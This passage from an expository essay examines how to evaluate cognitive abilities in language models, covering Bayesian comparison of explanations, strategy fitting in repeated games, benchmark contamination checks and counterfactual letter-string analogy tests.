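Millière and Hu also propose choosing the next experiment by how much uncertainty it should remove. In the example, the experimenter starts with 1.57 bits of uncertainty about the mechanism (a fair coin flip has one bit). On average, the standard story would remove 0.006 bits and the altered story would remove 0.36. With the auxiliary demand, the altered story would remove only 0.11 bits, so shortening it before running the test may be worthwhile.

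Comparing explanations this way requires each side to state, before the results come in, how probable its explanation makes each result. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro complains that some skeptics never do. They accept that a model performed well, then redescribe the performance as imitation, whatever it was. Gilestro asks them to name in advance a test with a measurable outcome that would change their minds, and that they would also accept for a person or an animal. If "mere mimicry" makes every result as probable as reasoning does, the Bayes factor is 1 on every test. The same requirement applies to anyone who explains away every failure as the result of auxiliary demands. Gilestro accepts that a particular objection about contamination can be correct, but opposes using it wholesale.

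### Does behavior need a theory before it counts?

Some critics of behavioral testing would reject this comparison from the start, because they don't count behavior as evidence of a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to expect the ability. People readily see minds in things that have none, as users of Weizenbaum's keyword program did in the 1960s. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, finds this rule about evidence in arguments by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller and the psychologist Gary Marcus. Bender and Koller hold that understanding language requires a connection between words and the world, and Marcus thinks that real generalization requires symbolic representations.

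In Rushing's formal version of the rule, *H* is the statement that the system has the ability, *E* is that it passes the test, and *A* is that it has the feature the theory requires. The symbol ¬ means "not".

1. Overall, passing makes no difference to the probability of the ability: Pr(*H* | *E*) = Pr(*H*).
2. Among systems with the feature, passing raises it: Pr(*H* | *E*, *A*) > Pr(*H* | *A*).
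3. Among systems without the feature, failing lowers it: Pr(*H* | ¬*E*, ¬*A*) < Pr(*H* | ¬*A*).
4. Among systems that pass, having the feature raises it: Pr(*H* | *E*, *A*) > Pr(*H* | *E*).

Rushing proves that these conditions imply Pr(*A* | ¬*E*) > Pr(*A* | *E*), which means that a system that fails the test is more likely to have the feature than one that passes. By this logic, failing to answer our questions would make a trash can a better candidate for connecting words to the world.

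The proof is short. Among systems that pass, let *p* be the chance of having the ability for those with the feature and *q* for those without it. Let *r* and *s* be the same two chances among systems that fail. The feature is present in a share *a* of the systems that pass and a share *b* of those that fail. Conditions 2 to 4 amount to *p* > *r*, *q* > *s* and *p* > *q*. By condition 1, the ability is equally common among systems that pass and systems that fail:

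*ap* + (1 − *a*)*q* = *br* + (1 − *b*)*s*

Suppose that *a* is at least as large as *b*. Then the left side is at least *bp* + (1 − *b*)*q*, because *p* > *q*. That is more than the right side, because *p* > *r* and *q* > *s*, so the two sides can't be equal. Therefore *a* is smaller than *b*.

Passing is evidence of the ability both among systems with the feature and among systems without it. When the two groups are combined, passing can be neutral evidence only if the systems that pass come disproportionately from the group where the ability is rarer.

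The result doesn't depend much on condition 3. Even if behavior reveals nothing about systems without the feature, which makes *q* equal to *s*, the conclusion still follows as long as some of the systems that pass have the feature.

More importantly, the four conditions all concern the same test. Rushing acknowledges that Marcus treats success at a familiar game as no evidence of understanding, but failure on a slightly changed version as strong evidence against it. These are different tests, and in the worked example they have very different Bayes factors. Someone can therefore dismiss passes on standard items and take results on altered items seriously without contradiction.

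Rushing also considers a weaker rule, on which passing raises the probability of the ability by a very small amount, and argues that in most cases it leads to the same absurdity. This is doubtful if the feature is rare. Imagine 10,000 systems, of which 100 have it:

| | Pass | Have the ability | Fail | Have the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 systems with the feature | 90 | 72 | 10 | 2 |
| 9,900 systems without it | 4,910 | 5 | 4,990 | 2 |

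Learning that a system passed raises the probability of the ability by less than one percentage point, from 0.8% to 1.5%. Conditions 2 to 4 all hold without an absurd result, because the feature is still nine times as common among systems that pass as among those that fail. This is consistent with Rushing's theorem about the weaker rule, which requires only that passing make little difference either among systems with the feature or among those without it. A skeptic already believes that passing makes little difference among systems without the feature.

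But this result gives the skeptic little support. Passing the test nearly doubled the probability that the model has the ability, with a Bayes factor of 1.9. The increase looks negligible only because Rushing's weaker rule measures evidence in percentage points, and almost any single result adds few points when the prior is low.

### Fitting strategies to choices in two games

A long series of choices gives many more chances to find where rival explanations' predictions differ than a single pass-or-fail result does. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used two repeated games to study whether players reason about what an opponent is thinking. The data came from 251 people and 2,099 model agents. The agents were repeated runs of four models from 2025 and earlier (Gemini 2.0 Flash, a DeepSeek chat model, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5), so they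 were much less varied than their number suggests.

In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does better by working if the employer inspects and by shirking otherwise. People and models always played the employee, for 150 rounds, against a program that learned from their choices. Sohail and colleagues compared four strategies:

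- **Fixed rate.** The player works with some constant probability, regardless of what has happened.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The player repeats whatever has paid off and ignores the employer's choices.
- **Fictitious play.** The player estimates from past rounds how likely the employer is to inspect, and responds to that estimate.
- **Influence play.** The player also considers that the employer is watching. An employer who has just seen the employee work may stop inspecting, which makes it a good time to shirk.

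In fictitious play, the player estimates the probability *q* that the employer will not inspect, and after each round moves *q* part of the way toward what the employer just did. If *q* is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.3 and the employer does not inspect, *q* becomes 0.5 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.65. The value of working, 50 − 100*q*, is then −15, so the player leans toward shirking. Influence play adds a term for the effect of the player's own last move. If the weight on that term is zero, influence play is the same as fictitious play.

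The researchers compared the strategies using the leave-one-out information criterion. It estimates the probability a strategy would give to each choice after being fitted to all the others. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, multiplied by −2, so lower scores are better. Over 100 choices, a strategy that gives each choice a probability of 0.5 scores about 139, and one that gives each 0.7 scores about 71.

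Some of the agents also had to predict the employer's move in each round before making their own. This raised the payoffs of all three models that tried it:

| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | At chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |

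People averaged about 27, and GPT-5, which reasons before answering without special instructions, averaged 26.6.

Sohail and colleagues credit the gain to better reasoning about the opponent's actions. That may be right for GPT-4.1, but DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. Another explanation is that predicting first made the models repeat the same choice less often. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek worked in only 1.4% of rounds and changed its choice in 0.4%, which a learning opponent can easily exploit. When it predicted first, it worked in 40% of rounds and changed its choice in 39%. Across all groups, including people, those that switched more often earned more. A condition that told the models only to vary their choices would help separate the two explanations.

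The prompt also changed the best-fitting strategy from reinforcement learning to fictitious play for DeepSeek, and from reinforcement learning to influence play for GPT-4.1. No learning strategy fitted Gemini better than the fixed rate until it had to make predictions, and then influence play fitted best. Influence play was also the best fit for GPT-5 and for people. These results don't show that the prompt got the models to think about the employer's mind. A prompt that asks for a prediction and then a choice already has the form of fictitious play, and Gemini's predictions were wrong more often than right even when its choices best fitted influence play, the most sophisticated strategy on the list.

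### The best of the candidates

The strategy that scores best in such a comparison can still predict poorly. Influence play's score over roughly 10,000 human choices corresponds to giving each actual choice a probability of about 0.54, compared with 0.50 for a coin flip. Its advantage over the fixed rate was about 0.6% per choice.

Reinforcement learning scored far better on this measure for DeepSeek under the ordinary prompt, at about 0.95 per choice, but it described DeepSeek's behavior poorly. When the researchers had the fitted strategy play the game, it worked in 66% of rounds, while DeepSeek worked in 1.4%. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 59% and 5%. A strategy can fit well and still simulate badly because the fit score tests each prediction using the player's real history. A simulation builds on its own earlier choices, so small errors can accumulate.

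Influence play passed this check for people, matching their rates of working and switching and their payoffs to within 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-5, it matched the rate of working and the payoffs, but influence play switched in 43% of rounds while GPT-5 switched in 53%.

DeepSeek's case also shows that the result depends heavily on which strategies are compared. The four candidates did not include simply repeating the previous choice. Since DeepSeek switched in only 0.4% of rounds, a rule that repeats the last choice 99.6% of the time would score about 400, much better than the winner's 708, since lower scores are better. In Bayesian terms, leaving this rule out amounts to giving it a prior probability of zero, which no amount of data can raise.

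Researchers can also check whether the comparison can distinguish the candidate strategies. In a model-recovery test, they simulate players who use each strategy, run the full comparison on the simulated choices and count how often the right strategy wins. Suppose influence play wins for 95% of simulated influence players but also for 40% of simulated fictitious players. A win for influence play then favors it over fictitious play by a Bayes factor of only 95 ÷ 40, or about 2.4. This confusion is likely when the weight that separates the two strategies is close to zero. A parameter-recovery test checks whether fitting the correct strategy gives back the learning rates and other settings used in the simulation. Sohail and colleagues report good to excellent parameter recovery for the winners in their other game. Neither test can identify a strategy that the researchers left out of the comparison.

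That other game was rock-paper-scissors, though for the models the moves were labeled J, Q and Z. The opponents were programs that reasoned to different depths. The simplest followed a pattern in past choices, the next anticipated a player who followed such a pattern, and the most sophisticated anticipated a player who reasoned like the second. GPT-5 earned more than people did and, unlike them, did better as the opponents became more sophisticated. DeepSeek did worse than people.

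The fitted strategies don't match these results. The same strategy best fit the choices of people and DeepSeek. In it, the player keeps revising their beliefs about how deeply the opponent reasons. A different strategy best fit GPT-5's choices, in which the player also simulates opponents of increasing depth but updates their confidence by a simpler rule. The strategy that best fit people's choices fit GPT-5's equally well before the comparison penalized it for having five adjustable parameters instead of three. Such penalties guard against strategies flexible enough to fit noise, but they don't make a network with billions of weights more likely to use the strategy with fewer parameters.

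*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) fitted several accounts of how models estimate quantities. In one account, the model averages what it perceives with a fixed expectation. In another, it updates its expectation after every trial. The study relies less on which account fits best than on whether the estimates shift as a Bayesian estimator's should when the experimental conditions change. There is no reason to expect an account that fits one condition by coincidence to keep fitting under others. However, this method reveals little about very accurate models, because their estimates show hardly any pull toward an expectation.

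### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people left out of the training better than specialized psychological models did. It also predicted choices in some experiments with new cover stories or a changed structure.

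Centaur's success at predicting new people's choices in familiar experiments is only weak evidence that it shares people's mechanisms. The Bayes factor is close to 1, because a large network trained on 10 million examples might well learn the statistical patterns in human choices in some other way. The changed experiments are better evidence, for the same reason that altered stories are, though how much better depends on how far they differ from the 160 experiments in the training data.

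*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova et al., 2025) found the same gap between prediction and simulation as in the inspection game. Centaur predicted people's next choices well when it could see their previous ones, but its behavior diverged systematically from theirs when it generated all the choices itself. *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory* (Bowers et al., 2025) tested whether Centaur has human limits. People can usually repeat back about seven digits, but Centaur could recall as many as 256.

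*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), which compares language models' decisions with known patterns in people's, argues that similar behavior does not imply a shared mechanism, because other theories may predict the same behavior. This is sound, but the paper also claims that divergent behavior does imply distinct mechanisms, which is too strong. An auxiliary demand or a difference in capacity can make the same procedure give different answers. For example, Centaur could in principle recall digits the way people do but with a much larger store.

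Errors would be more informative than the length of the list. People trying to remember a string of letters tend to confuse those whose names sound alike, such as B and V, even when they have only seen the letters in print. This suggests that they remember the letters as sounds. A model that made the same confusions would be more likely to share this mechanism, but a model that recalled every string perfectly would provide no errors to compare.

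## Memorized items and newly made items

Most companies don't publish what their language models read in training, so researchers who suspect that a model was trained on test items usually have to look for signs of it in the model's answers. One check is to give the model the beginning of a test item and see whether it produces the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) did this with MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from Alibaba, completed 54.6% of the problems exactly when given the first 60% of each, and 39.2% when given the first 40%. On problems published after its training, the rate was close to zero.

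The comparison with later problems matters because a model can complete some texts correctly without having seen them. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists passages that models completed word for word even though the researchers had filtered them out of the training data. The passages include a run of December dates and a numbered list of US presidents with their terms of office. Mathematics problems can also have predictable endings, such as a request to give the answer as a fraction in lowest terms. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) found that in all seven models it tested, the completion check flagged far fewer problems when more words were missing. It corrects for predictable endings by comparing models from different families. An ending that they all produce is probably predictable, while one that only one family produces is more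 likely to come from memory. After this correction, a signal specific to the Qwen2.5 models remained, regardless of how much of the problem they received.

Another check is to reword an item, keep its answer, and compare a model's accuracy on the two versions. A model that relies on the stored wording should do worse on the new version. But rewording can also make an item harder, so people need to be tested on both versions as a control. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell reworded the correct answers in 18 published story analogies. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%. Many of the original answers had matched the opening story almost sentence by sentence, and the rewording removed that clue. With only 18 stories, it is hard to tell whether the rewording really affected GPT-4 more than it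 affected people.

Where developers make output probabilities available, researchers can also measure the probability a model gives to an item's exact wording. If the model gives each of the last 20 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole continuation has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 0.5 per token, it would be about one in a million. Predictable text can also get a high probability, so it is useful to compare the published wording with an equally natural rewording. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) describes a related method that looks for "peaked" outputs, where a model puts nearly all its probability on one continuation. A model that is confident in an easy answer will also produce a peaked output.

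### Personality questionnaires

Psychologists' questionnaires are a special case, because researchers give them to models to find out about the models' character, and the questionnaires come with published scoring rules. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four of them, which measure personality traits, values, moral attitudes and "dark" traits such as narcissism. Each model did five tasks:

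| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an item, given the questionnaire's name and the item's number (similarity to the real text; 1 is identical) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a short definition of the trait |
| Fill in an item's missing key word | 39% | 79% | No figure for an unexposed model |
| Name the trait that an item measures (1 is perfect) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.2 for guessing among five traits |
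| Give the score for each possible answer (average error in points) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
| Choose an answer that earns a requested score (average error in points) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

Han and colleagues conclude that two of the questionnaires, a personality inventory and a survey of values, show strong contamination. The evidence is much stronger for GPT-5 than for the average model. The average model's attempts to write out the items were no closer to the real text than a one-line definition of the trait would be.

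The last three tasks are weak evidence of memory, because a model could do well on them by understanding the items. Anyone who knows what extraversion is can see that "I see myself as someone who is reserved" measures it, and that agreeing should lower the score. The missing-word task is more informative, but some key words are easy to guess, and nobody knows how often a model that had never seen the items would guess them. Han and colleagues use the lowest-scoring models as a rough substitute for such a model. A better comparison would be newly written items about the same traits, with their key words removed in the same way.

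A model's ability to produce a requested score matters whether or not it comes from memory, because a model that can answer as an extravert or an introvert on demand may also give the answers it associates with an expected profile when nobody has requested one.

### Three checks on one benchmark

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 school, university and professional subjects, and its questions have been online for years. Reddy M and Karmakar applied three checks to it, using six models from 2024 and 2025.

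They searched the web for 513 of the questions and counted a question as contaminated if the search results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. By this measure, 13.8% were contaminated. They then multiplied the accuracy, the contaminated share and a constant (0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 ≈ 0.04) to estimate that contamination had raised scores by about four percentage points. This calculation would have given the same result if no model had memorized any of the questions.

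Next, they had GPT-4o reword 100 other questions. Average accuracy across models fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on the reworded versions, and to 54.5% on versions that described the subject indirectly instead of naming it. GPT-4o scored higher on its own rewordings, at 67.7% compared with 58.8% on the originals. No people answered the reworded questions, so the drop in average accuracy may partly reflect harder or less clear questions. The study's figures also conflict. Averaging by subject instead gives 66.0% on the original questions, even though both averages cover the same answers and the subjects had about equal numbers of questions.

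In the last check, the models had to restore a missing word in the question or the text of a missing wrong option. By this check, 72.5% of the 513 questions counted as memorized. The models restored 47.4% of the missing words exactly, compared with the 0.002% expected from picking words at random. Random picking is a weak comparison, because the rest of the question can make the missing word easy to guess. A reader who has never seen the question "Which part of a cell produces most of its ____?" can still supply "energy". Restoring a wrong option, which the models did 14.2% of the time, is better evidence because there is usually less reason to choose one exact wording. But some wrong options are also easy to guess, such as 16 when the other three are 2, 4 and 8. Questions written after the models' training would show how often the models can restore text by guessing, but the study includes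 none.

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 never restored a word or an option exactly, but 76.6% of its attempts at the missing options overlapped substantially with the originals. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret this as a distinctive, "distributed" form of memory. It may instead be a scoring problem, because a long response full of intermediate reasoning shares words with many possible options but matches none exactly. DeepSeek-R1 also scored only 29.2% on the original multiple-choice questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the scoring missed many of its answers there too.

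### Remembering the question and remembering the answer

A model that can recite a mathematics problem may have memorized the solution too, or only the question. In either case, it may be able to solve the problem without help from memory, just as a mathematician who knows an old exam question by heart can still work out the answer.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 63.8% of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 80% of each problem's text. Memory probably contributed, since a problem without its ending often has no definite answer. But the model could have recalled the rest of the question and then solved it. In other cases, the missing text may have only specified the form of the answer, which a solver doesn't need. Changing a problem, for example by replacing one number, can show whether the model recalls the answer itself.

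A model may have seen an item in training even if it fails to recite it. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by training other companies' models further on examples of written reasoning, and some of them started as Qwen2.5-Math models. *How Much Is Left Matters* found almost no recall specific to those models, although the completion check heavily flags the Qwen models they came from. The newer models were still built on whatever the Qwen models were trained on. The further training may have changed how they complete half a problem without removing everything they had learned from that problem.

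The training data may also include a translation of an item, or an article that explains the answer in different words. The model then couldn't recite the item's original wording, but the exposure could still help it answer. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) looked for training passages that a small open model could continue word for word, and found many software licenses and other boilerplate. These appear many times in training data, which probably makes them much easier to recite than a puzzle that appeared a few times.

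Olmo 3's developers have published its training data, so the completion check's results can be compared with it directly. *How Much Is Left Matters* reports that the problems the check flagged for Olmo 3 did not match where MATH-500 occurs in that data. The check can therefore flag items that were not in the training data and miss items that were, so it can't show that an item is new.

### Letter strings in a new alphabet

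Writing new items avoids some of these difficulties. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), Webb, Holyoak and Lu tested GPT-3 on new letter-string problems. They used six kinds of change, such as replacing the last letter with its successor, removing a repeated letter or sorting a string. They made some problems harder by doubling letters, reversing the order or otherwise making the second string differ from the first. GPT-3 was more accurate overall than the 57 students tested, and both tended to do worse on the same types of problem.

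Hodel and West objected that GPT-3 might have been trained on such puzzles. They also suggested a reason why people and GPT-3 struggle with the same problems. People find complicated letter strings hard, so they may write fewer solutions to them, and a model that relies on its training text would then do badly on them too.

A few weeks earlier, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) had proposed changing the rules of a familiar task instead of only its questions. The paper describes a task as a function that turns an input *x* into an answer *y* under background conditions *w*. Most tests use new values of *x*, but Wu and colleagues changed *w* and called the results counterfactual tasks.

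When the task is addition, for example, *w* normally includes base ten. In base nine, the digits only go up to 8, and 27 + 35 = 63. The 7 and the 5 make twelve, which is one nine and three ones, so you write 3 and carry 1. The next column is then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. The method of adding columns and carrying is the same as in base ten.

GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly every time in base ten but only 23.4% of the time in base nine, or 38.6% when the prompt asked it to think step by step. It might have ignored the instruction about the base, so Wu and colleagues used a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer also depends on the new conditions. They asked, for example, which number comes after 28. The answer is 29 in base ten and 30 in base nine. GPT-4 got 90% of these questions right, so it had mostly taken in the instruction.

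GPT-4 did better in base eight (82.3%) and base sixteen (63.0%) than in base nine or base eleven (38.4%), although nine and eleven are closer to ten. Programmers use bases eight and sixteen, so the training text probably contains more examples of them. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, accuracy in base nine rose to 88.4%. This suggests that GPT-4 could do more than recite sums, and Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

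Hodel and West applied the same idea to letter strings, with an alphabet in this order (spaced in fives to make counting easier):

xylkw bfztn jrqah vgmuo pdics e

They also increased the interval between letters from one place to two. The preprint of a later reply by Webb's team, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, contains an item of this sort:

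If *q a h v* changes to *q a h m*, what does *k w b f* change to?

The first three letters stay the same, so the rule has to explain how *v* becomes *m*. In the new alphabet, *v* is the 16th letter and *m* the 18th, so the last letter has moved forward two places. The last letter of *k w b f* is *f*, which is 7th, and two places after it comes *t*. The answer is *k w b t*. Other procedures lead to other answers:

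| Answer | Procedure |
|---|---|
| *k w b t* | Move the last letter forward two places in the new alphabet |
| *k w b z* | Move it forward one place in the new alphabet |
| *k w b h* | Move it forward two places in the ordinary alphabet |
| *k w b m* | Replace the last letter with *m* |

A solver who had found the rule but kept using the familiar alphabet would answer *k w b h*. The answer *k w b z* would suggest that the solver had trouble measuring the interval.

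GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of Hodel and West's problems in four of the six types. The 121 students they tested remained about as accurate as on the original problems. GPT-3 did well only at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, and Hodel and West note that neither requires producing a letter that isn't already in the string. Unfamiliar letter order can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3's accuracy also fell on most types when the alphabet was in its ordinary order and only the interval had changed.

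Lewis and Mitchell then varied the amount of scrambling. They reported their first results in 2024 in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* and later added harder problems and other kinds of puzzle. They made 28 alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and made others from non-letter symbols. On the simplest problems, across all alphabets, people were right 75.4% of the time, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People's accuracy hardly depended on the alphabet, while the models' accuracy dropped as the alphabets became stranger and was lowest with symbols. On problems with one added complication, the gap was much smaller, with people right 35.8% of the time and GPT-4 27.1%.

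Lewis and Mitchell checked comprehension by asking for the letter after or before a given one. Even for letters that had moved, GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly and got the previous one right 97% of the time. It therefore seemed to understand the new alphabets, but it still failed at the analogies.

### Did the new problems also test counting?

Webb's team replied that the new problems had added an auxiliary demand. A solver has to count places in an unfamiliar alphabet to see that *m* comes two places after *v*, and language models of the time were bad at counting. In the journal version of their reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) report that GPT-4 identified the interval between two letters of the new alphabet only 10.8% of the time.

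They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without code, GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the problems. With code, it did about as well as 196 people recruited online. When the researchers told this version not to use code, accuracy fell back to 22.5%, so the improvement came from running code. Asking GPT-4 to reason in words helped much less. Without being told what the code should do, the model wrote code that looked up each letter's position, which turned *q a h v* and *q a h m* into lists whose last numbers differed by two.

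The problems had been online since 2023, and this GPT-4's training data, which ran to the end of that year, may have included them. Webb and colleagues therefore also tested it on a second alphabet that they made themselves, and GPT-4 with code did almost equally well. Without code, an older GPT-4 whose training data ended before Hodel and West published their problems did about as badly as the newer one. Both results make it unlikely that GPT-4 had memorized the answers.

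The errors also partly fit the counting explanation. In the preprint's data, GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 problems at interval one and 30 of 60 at interval two. Nine of the 30 errors at interval two came from one problem type, extending a sequence. In those nine, GPT-4 wrongly treated the interval as one without using code to measure it.

Many of the other errors followed a valid rule that the answer key didn't accept. In one problem, *x k l y w* changes to *x y l k w*, and the solver has to change *h r q a j* in the same way. Sorting by the new alphabet gives *j r q a h*, the key's answer. But the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives *h a q r j*. By the preprint's count, 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors (46%) followed an alternative rule like this, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

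Lewis and Mitchell rejected the counting explanation. They pointed out that a solver doesn't need to know that *b* is the 6th letter and *p* the 21st, only what "next" means in the alphabet printed above the problem. They added that Hofstadter and Mitchell had designed letter strings to avoid arithmetic about letter positions.

This objection is stronger for problems with an interval of one, which require little more than naming the next letter. GPT-4 could do that almost perfectly. At interval two, the solver has to discover how far apart two letters are, and naming the next letter doesn't test this. Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension check therefore suited most of their own problems, but it was a poor match for half of those in the reply. Since GPT-4 could find the next letter, it must have had some ability to count in such alphabets. Its difficulty seems to have been in recognizing the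 distance between two letters.

In the experiment with code, the code measured the distances between letters, but it also replaced an unfamiliar alphabet with ordinary numbers, and the training data must contain an enormous number of puzzles about number sequences. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one is part of how people reason by analogy. That is reasonable as a description of the model and its code together, but it doesn't tell us which of the two kinds of help GPT-4 needed. A tool that reported only how far apart two letters are would help with the counting while leaving the strings as letters.

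### The same problems in 2026

The GPT-3 and GPT-4 scores are now dated. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five newer models the problems from the reply. Each model configuration answered 1,200 problems, 100 for each of the six types at each interval.

| Model | Interval one | Interval two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
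| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

Long and colleagues compare these scores with the 51.5% that people achieved at interval two in the study by Webb's team. Four of the five models beat that figure, but it is a modest standard, because the 97 people in that group each did six problems in at most ten minutes, for three dollars.

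The setup Long and colleagues describe includes no tool for running code. If GPT-5.4 had none, the new alphabet and the need to measure intervals are no longer obstacles for a strong reasoning model. Reasoning effort made a difference, since GPT-5.4 scored 89.33% at interval one on its lowest setting. A model that writes out intermediate steps can use them to list the letters' positions, much as GPT-4 did with code. The scores don't show that GPT-5.4 works this way, or how GPT-3 solved the original problems in 2022.

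The scores are also weaker evidence of reasoning than they would have been in 2023. All 1,200 problems use Hodel and West's alphabet, which has been public since then. Webb's team put the problems online along with GPT-4's complete responses, including its code and explanations, and any of these models has more than enough capacity to store the answers. Even a model that had stored none of them might have learned the order of this alphabet, which would then no longer be unfamiliar.

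The weaker models' errors suggest that they had not memorized the whole set. At interval two, Qwen3.8-27B solved 3% of the problems that require repairing a sequence with one wrong letter, GLM-5.3 solved 7% and Kimi-K3 48%. A model that recalled the other published answers should have recalled the answers to these problems too, since they were in the same files. Some of the errors may be answers that follow a valid alternative rule. All ten of GPT-4's attempts at this type of problem at interval two had followed such a rule, and Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the key as correct.

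GPT-5.4 made too few errors for them to be informative in this way. It gave the researchers' preferred answer 97 times out of 100, which is itself a little odd. If 39% of people's errors at interval two followed valid alternative rules, as in Lewis and Mitchell's data, then about 19 of every 100 human answers were reasonable but marked wrong. A careful solver who always looks for the more abstract rule would match the answer key as often as GPT-5.4 did, and so would a model that had learned what this benchmark counts as correct.

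Researchers could largely settle whether GPT-5.4 depends on the published set by drawing a new alphabet for every problem, as Lewis and Mitchell did on a smaller scale, and comparing the model's accuracy with that on the old alphabet. If accuracy stayed near 97%, neither stored answers nor familiarity with one alphabet could explain the result. Long and colleagues leave other alphabets to future work and caution against treating their scores as evidence of general reasoning ability.

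### Three ways for a problem to be new

Such a test would still use a kind of puzzle that has been public for years. Whether it would count as new depends on which of three things has to be new.

A novel item is one the model has not seen before, but its format or the procedure for solving it may be familiar. The format is new if the model has not seen problems of that kind presented in that way. The procedure is new if solving the problem takes steps, or a combination of steps, that the model has not practiced on other problems.

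| Problem | Item | Format | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 1,200 published letter strings, for a model trained in 2026 | Old | Old | Old |
| A similar letter string in a freshly drawn alphabet | New | Old | Old |
| Digit Matrices, for GPT-3 in 2022 | New | New | Probably old |
| A letter string in which every letter used moves to the end of the alphabet | New | Probably new | Possibly new |

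A model can't recall the answer to a newly made item, but it may still use a shortcut it learned from other problems in the same format. Someone who has seen many letter-string puzzles might try "advance the last letter" before looking closely at the example.

The Digit Matrices are grids of numbers with one number missing. Webb, Holyoak and Lu invented them for their study, modeling them on a well-known picture test, and GPT-3 did better on them than 40 students. Both the items and the written format were new. When Lewis and Mitchell later replaced the digits with symbols, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 79.2%. When they instead moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random place in the grid, its accuracy fell to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 correctly identified the blank's location in all nine positions they checked.

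In the original format, the missing number comes last, so a model that predicts the next token only has to continue the text. When the blank is in the middle, the model has to use numbers that come after it. The rules behind the grid are the same in both cases, so a passing score on the original version depended partly on where the blank was, even though no model could have memorized the items.

Novelty by procedure is the hardest to establish. Experimenters can make an item new by drawing it at random, and they can check a format against the date when a model's training data ends, but nobody has a list of the procedures that a model has practiced. Addition in base nine uses the familiar column method with a different number for carrying, and scrambled letter strings become ordinary number sequences once the solver has looked up the positions. Even the last puzzle in the table, in which the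 alphabet changes while the solver is using it, resembles a method that programmers have long used to compress data. In this method, called move-to-front coding, each symbol moves to the front of a list after its use. A model that has read about it and worked through examples has practiced something very similar to the puzzle.

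## Altered false-belief stories that make the shortcut fail

Experimenters can test a model for one shortcut even if they can't tell which procedures it has practiced. They can alter a story that the model answers correctly, for example by having Sally stay and watch Anne move the marble. They should keep the rest of the story the same, so that little else could explain a wrong answer.

### A horse, chimpanzees and two pairs of goggles

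Researchers who study animals have worked this way for over a century. Clever Hans was a German horse who seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. Observers suspected his trainer of signaling to him, but Hans also answered when the trainer was away, and an official inquiry in 1904 judged his abilities genuine. Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation in 1907. Hans failed if he couldn't see the questioner's face, or if the questioner didn't know the answer. He stopped tapping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression, which Pfungst couldn't suppress in his own face.

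Chimpanzee behavior was harder to interpret. In experiments around 2000, a low-ranking chimpanzee tended to go for food that a dominant rival couldn't see. It may have understood what the rival saw, or it may have followed a rule about behavior, such as "leave food alone if a dominant animal has faced it with nothing in between". What an animal sees depends on where its eyes point and what is in the way, so a rule of this kind can produce the same behavior as real mind-reading in almost any natural scene.

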